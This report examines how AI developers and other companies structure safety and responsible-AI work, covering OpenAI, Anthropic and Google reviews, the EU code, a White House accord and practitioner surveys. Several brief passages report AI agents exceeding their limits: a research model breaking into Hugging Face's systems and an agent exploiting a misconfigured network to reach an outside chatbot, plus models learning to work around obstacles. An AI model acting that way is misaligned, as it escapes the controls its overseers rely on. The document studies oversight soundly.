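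EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It also reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage.

The review before internal deployment is valuable because employees' use of a model is already risky. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A company that reviewed only product launches would miss these risks.

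But the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still at the research stage, so a review between stages would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable.

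Central staff can also act during training, as a second incident shows. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent working on a search task exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

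Detection was fast, but stopping was slow. OpenAI now has a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their program. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.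 On either account, OpenAI divides this work by type of danger, so these leaders aren't spokes in the sense of people placed in each product group.

OpenAI uses the word "embedded" for outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. The programme has rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes. These assessors could combine good access with more independence than employees have. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

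### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic described a similar sequence in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), the company's published account of how it tested the model. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees Anthropic's policy on severe risks. Those two decided what level of protection the model needed.

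This gives the critics a defined task, which many internal reviewers lack. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and added regular risk reports, so the steps for its newest models may differ.

Another Anthropic team, Safeguards, works on misuse. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the rules for users, builds classifiers to detect violations, and monitors product use. It also works with the teams that fine-tune the models, so it can request changes to Claude's responses as well as filters. The team thus combines several functions of a hub. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether any Safeguards members sit permanently in a training team or product group.

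Google's documentation for the Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes two kinds of testing. The developers run safety tests throughout training to guide their own work, while people outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. These evaluators share general findings with the developers but keep the test prompts secret, so that the developers can't train the model to pass those particular tests. This secrecy may make faults harder to fix, because the developers can't see which prompts the model failed.

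The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework had governance bodies approve the company's response to severe risks. It named two councils in Google DeepMind and one in trust and safety. The framework doesn't describe staff embedded in product groups. Google transferred DeepMind's responsibility team in September 2026, which may have changed who does some of the testing.

### How the EU code allocates responsibility

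OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. It asks companies to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons:

- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces the risks. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, can hold this.
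- **Ownership** of the risks themselves. This goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or head of product, who then assign parts of it to managers of particular research areas or products.
- **Support and monitoring** of the risk owners. At least one executive holds this, and that person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole process is adequate and reporting to the board or a similar body. An internal audit chief could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

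This is close to the three lines of defence. A company that matches all four descriptions can presume that it has met this part of the code, but companies can also comply in other ways. Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A hub-and-spoke company could fit this scheme quite easily. Its hub would provide support and monitoring, and its product leaders would own risks with help from embedded representatives. But the code doesn't require that structure. The managers who own risks could instead do all the work themselves or rely on one central team, as long as the responsibilities were clear and properly resourced.

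OpenAI's published framework covers only part of what the code calls for. For EU purposes, it gives oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, but its section on responsibility doesn't name the executives who own the risks or the one who monitors them. This omission has mattered more since July, because a vice president who runs both research and safety couldn't also be the independent monitor that the code describes. The chief compliance officer could be, and OpenAI may well have made that appointment without publishing it.

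### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord originally had no dates.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

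Like the EU code, the accord doesn't prescribe a hub-and-spoke structure. The commitment to an internal team suggests a central group, but a company could meet it with five people who read reports and have no right to stop anything. The accord also sets a deadline for hiring auditors but none for them to finish their work. If each company writes "minimum internal standards" that it already meets, the standards could have the same weakness as letting a product team choose its own fairness target. An auditor who publishes the standards and the failures would make that harder to hide.

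### Central authority or people in the training team

One view is that model-level safety needs a central authority outside the training team that can stop a training run or a release, because the team wants to finish training and a fault in the model reaches every product. The opposing view is that outsiders arrive too late to have any effect, because the training team chooses the data and which behaviour to reward, often day by day.

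OpenAI's Control Room can halt a run without the agreement of anyone on the training team, which suggests that safety staff can have some effect without working inside training teams. But halting a model doesn't improve its behavior when it restarts. If a model learns to work around obstacles because training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, someone who understands the training closely has to change the reward.

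A central group's authority also depends on what it knows about the model. An advisory group that reads a capabilities report learns only about what the report's writers chose to test. If only the training team understands the model, the central group has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the training team has the real authority. The central group can get evidence that doesn't come through the training team from monitoring that the team can't switch off, secret tests like Google's, and critics like Anthropic's stress-testing team.

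The two views conflict less if a company separates the power to shape a model from the power to stop it. I would put the people who shape the model's behaviour in the training team, under the research leader, and judge them partly on how the model behaves. The training team then becomes another place for an embedded representative, alongside the product groups. The people who can stop a training run should report to somebody else and see the raw test results and monitoring alerts. The EU code similarly separates the executives responsible for risks from the executive who monitors those risks.

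This costs more than either arrangement alone, because people who understand frontier training are scarce and the company needs some on both sides. A small developer may have to choose. I would have it keep its experts in the training team and hire outsiders for the independent check, provided they have enough access to challenge the team's conclusions. The case for letting people outside the team stop work is strongest for dangers that could cause damage during training or internal testing. The damage in July happened during testing, when there was no launch to delay.

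## What studies show about the conditions for success

Most of the case for a hub-and-spoke structure rests on theory, incidents and companies' own accounts. Since about 2019, researchers have also asked people in industry what helps and hinders responsible AI work. Their studies provide fairly good evidence of what these people need from their companies, but much less evidence of whether meeting those needs makes products safer.

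### From volunteers to official jobs

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. They classed the practices they heard about as common, emerging or only hoped for.

| | Common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies act | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before launch, in a few companies | Early enough to anticipate risks |
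| How they measure success | Revenue, clicks and other business measures | Company-wide measures of responsible AI risk | Effects on society, included in product teams' targets |
| Who does the work | Individuals with unclear roles, many of them volunteers | Staff embedded in product groups or working across them, review boards, managers who take escalated cases | Everyone involved in a product, with a report required before release |

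The parts of a hub-and-spoke structure were still unusual. Fourteen of the 26 people worked on responsible AI without a team. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

Interviewees said that embedded and cross-product roles helped, but they also credited other kinds of support, so the study can't show what the roles achieved by themselves. Most people with official roles valued being able to shape the job to fit their company. It also helped if they could escalate problems to management and if somebody held product teams to their commitments. Embedded staff often had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users, which didn't fit it well. Several senior people thought colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority, so junior champions may have less influence.

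Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend and were describing what they would like, so their proposal doesn't show that such a veto works.

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues suggests that official roles have since become more common. In studies from before 2023, the work mostly depended on individuals who improvised. Later studies describe dedicated responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. For some practitioners, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards their performance targets.

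Some of this change could be due to whom the researchers interviewed. Once companies employ responsible AI staff, researchers can interview them, and they will report that the jobs exist. In one study in the review, Vaast partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people in July 2024, 13% said their organisation had hired AI compliance specialists and 6% said it had hired AI ethics specialists. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites a Stanford report that found 17% growth in AI governance roles in 2025.

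### What 161 studies agree on

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people in industry. Two of these date from 2019 and 49 from 2024. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and the surveys about 200.

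Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well but also have an interest in how others see it. Their findings are unflattering to companies, which somewhat eases the concern about bias.

More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than building and releasing AI. More than 120 also report that people lack the knowledge or training for the work, even when it is their job. In one study, practitioners applied all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some of the results to argue that their model was fair. More than 100 papers report that tools, policies and guidelines are too general for the product being built, as the studies of checklists and toolkits also found.

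These findings fit the argument for a hub-and-spoke structure, since a hub can provide training and representatives can adapt general tools. But they also fit almost any other structure in which people near the product have training and enough time.

The number of papers also doesn't measure how many companies were studied. Researchers often recruit through their own contacts, so 120 papers could include many people from the same few large firms. The review is also inconsistent about where participants worked. It says about 80% of studies had American participants in one passage and 38% in another.

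### Counting structures and scoring companies

Surveys cover more companies, but they mostly record which structures exist. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) reports an early 2024 survey of senior executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. About 52% of the companies had a responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines, and 46% had spread at least some of the responsibility across business units. The paper doesn't report how many had both, so the share with anything like a hub and spokes could be from zero to 46%.

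In its July 2024 survey, McKinsey asked more directly how companies divide the work. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the results, 57% of respondents' organisations centralised risk and compliance for AI, 30% used a hybrid and 13% distributed it. For AI strategy, a hybrid was the most common choice, at 48%. Companies seem more willing to share decisions about how to use AI than decisions about its risks.

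IAPP and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, found "no clear best practice" for organising a team in their *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. In one of the report's case studies, TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, has something close to a hub-and-spoke structure. Executives in each part of the business appoint "data stewards", who help their teams submit impact assessments and pass on information from a central Data & Trust Office. In another, Mastercard's structure is closer to a single central team, which screens AI projects, consults experts from other departments and sends potentially high-risk cases to a council of senior leaders. The case studies describe both structures favourably but include no figures on harm, so they give a company little basis for choosing between them.

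Other surveys use a maturity model, which grades a company's practices from basic to advanced. Reuel and colleagues scored each company separately on its organisation, such as its policies, training and leadership, and on the safeguards it had put into operation. They found that 72% of companies reached the top two of five levels for organisation, but only 7% did for safeguards.

Reuel and colleagues take this as a sign that companies plan better than they execute. They may be right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap because it gives partial credit for a half-developed policy and none for a half-introduced safeguard. A company halfway through every item would score 50 out of 100 for organisation and 0 for safeguards.

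McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores about 500 organisations on a four-level scale. Those with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance role or an ethics team, averaged 2.6, while those without one averaged 1.8. This fits the argument that somebody has to own the work. But governance is one of the five things McKinsey scores, so appointing an owner may raise the score directly.

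The average score in McKinsey's surveys rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at about 8%. Better practices may have offset the risks of using more AI, or helped companies notice incidents they would once have missed. The score may also have little to do with safety.

### What the company has to supply

The studies suggest six conditions for success that a hub and its representatives mostly can't create for themselves. The grades in the table are for evidence that each condition helps responsible AI work get done. The evidence that any of these conditions reduces harm is weak.

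| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Moderate | Interview studies agree, but well-funded companies differ in other ways too |
| Leadership support | Moderate | Interview studies agree, but support often comes without enough money |
| Company size | Moderate | Several surveys find more governance at larger companies |
| Customer demand | Weak | A few interview studies |
| Regulation | Mixed | It leads companies to create roles and rules, but practice may not follow |
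| Fit with existing development work | Moderate | Many practitioners ask for it, but few studies test it |

**Funding and leadership.** In the IAPP and Credo AI survey of more than 670 people, only 18% thought their AI governance budget was sufficient, and 64% thought it wasn't. But only 10% named a lack of board support as a challenge, so boards seem more willing to approve of this work than to fund it. Deng and colleagues report that leaders often push back when the work costs money or delays a launch, which is when their support matters most.

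McKinsey found much higher maturity at organisations that spend at least $25 million on responsible AI. Only large companies can spend that much, so their size may explain part of the difference.

A statement of principles from the top is also not enough. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a corporate group of more than 50 largely independent businesses. The paper doesn't name the group, but five of its nine authors work for the luxury group LVMH. The group had a responsible AI charter that formally applied to every business, but was still developing a central way to check compliance. Uptake varied widely and depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a business could deal with an incident without the others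 learning from it.

In two studies cited by Deng and colleagues, work on explaining a model's decisions got more support once customers visibly wanted it. Companies have much less of this incentive when the people at risk aren't customers, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software.

The evidence on regulation is the most contradictory. European practitioners often trace their awareness of responsible AI to the EU's data protection law, and people in many companies cite present or future laws when they ask for resources. However, researchers found companies in finance, human resources and healthcare that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided people who knew how to do it. Reuel and colleagues also found lower maturity scores at companies with more exposure to regulation. These companies may have harder problems to solve, or regulation may make their executives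 more aware of what is missing.

Deng and colleagues see a risk of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that change nothing. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on how some personnel departments responded to American anti-discrimination law with compliance structures that had little connection to real reform. A hub could become symbolic too if regulators check only that it exists.

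**Fit with development work.** A hub can influence this condition more than the others. Practitioners are more likely to use a tool if it is built into software they already use, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also observed. Reviews work better if they start early. Nineteen of the 161 papers propose something new for a particular field, application or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these with practitioners. Some practitioners praised the results, though that doesn't show their products became safer.

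### Why start-ups may be unable to staff it

People at start-ups often recognise that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive leaves them little time. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 36% of small companies had AI governance officers, compared with 62 to 64% of larger ones. Only 9% of small companies monitored their deployed AI systems for problems such as errors and misuse, compared with 48% of all companies surveyed.

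A very small company would also gain little from the structure, because shared tests and filters save money only when several products use them. In a start-up with 20 employees and one product, a full-time specialist would be 5% of the staff.

A small start-up still needs somebody to do safety and ethics work, because 20 people can build a product that millions use. The start-up could give one employee the right to delay a launch, use safety tests from the company that supplies its model, and pay an outsider to review its riskiest features. That employee would be under great pressure if the company was running out of money, so the outsider should be able to contact the board directly. The start-up would have more use for a hub and spokes once it had several products and its teams no longer talked every day.

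### What the evidence leaves out

Nearly all of these studies rely on what practitioners report about their own work. Interviews are a good way to find out whether practitioners have enough time and whether managers listen to them, but a poor way to find out how much harm the work prevented, because practitioners seldom know what would have happened otherwise. People in most jobs would also tell an interviewer that they need more support.

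Executives, by contrast, may describe their companies too favourably. Several of the surveys come from businesses that sell advice or software in this field, and the consultancy Accenture helped fund the one by Reuel and colleagues.

Another limitation is that most of the 161 studies don't focus on generative AI, where the stakes may be highest. Deng and colleagues call for research on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Findings about a bank's credit model may not apply to a lab that trains a new general-purpose model every few months.

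No published study appears to have compared central, embedded and hybrid structures by how much harm the companies' products caused. The 161-study review could have missed one that used only incident records, because it required research with practitioners. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a hybrid with common minimum standards, central tools and local implementation. It looks best on every point in their comparison with central and decentralised models, but the comparison is theoretical.

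The closest thing to a test of hub-and-spoke structures measures financial returns. According to State of AI's *How Fortune 500 Companies Structure AI Centers of Excellence*, a 2025 IBM survey of more than 600 chief AI officers found 36% higher returns on investment with centralised or hub-and-spoke AI organisations than with decentralised ones. That figure combines centralised and hub-and-spoke companies, so it can't show whether the spokes help. Financial returns are also a poor guide to safety, since a company can raise them by skipping tests.

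### A comparison that companies could run

A large company could test the structures on its own products. It would draw lots to divide its product groups into three sets:

- Central reviewers assess the products from outside.
- Embedded specialists write and apply their own group's rules.
- Embedded specialists apply the hub's rules and can escalate cases to it.

Each set should get the same total staff time, because otherwise the best-staffed arrangement might do best regardless of its structure. The company should exclude its most dangerous products from the comparison and keep its legal checks everywhere.

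Comparing the results by counting serious incidents is difficult because a good structure may increase reporting and because such incidents are rare. Suppose that 1% of launches cause a serious incident under one arrangement and 0.5% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 4,700 launches under each. At Microsoft's recent rate of generative AI reviews, reviewing both sets of launches would take almost four years.

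Outside testers could instead examine each product at launch, without knowing which arrangement it came from, and record whether it has a serious problem. If they find serious problems in 20% of launches under one arrangement and 10% under another, about 200 launches under each would be enough to detect the difference. Launches from the same product group tend to resemble one another, so more are needed. With ten launches per group and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company would need about 290 launches for each arrangement, or 87 product groups in all. Few companies have that many, so several might have to pool their results.

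The company should also record how early teams found each problem, how many serious cases nobody escalated, how often safeguards blocked legitimate requests, and how long launches were delayed. It should keep collecting this data for at least two years, since a representative who starts out independent may lose that independence by her twentieth month.

A company that won't randomise could still learn something from its next reorganisation by moving teams in stages and having the same outside testers evaluate its products before and after each move. Google has had several chances to do this while reorganising its responsible AI staff, but it doesn't appear to have published any such results.
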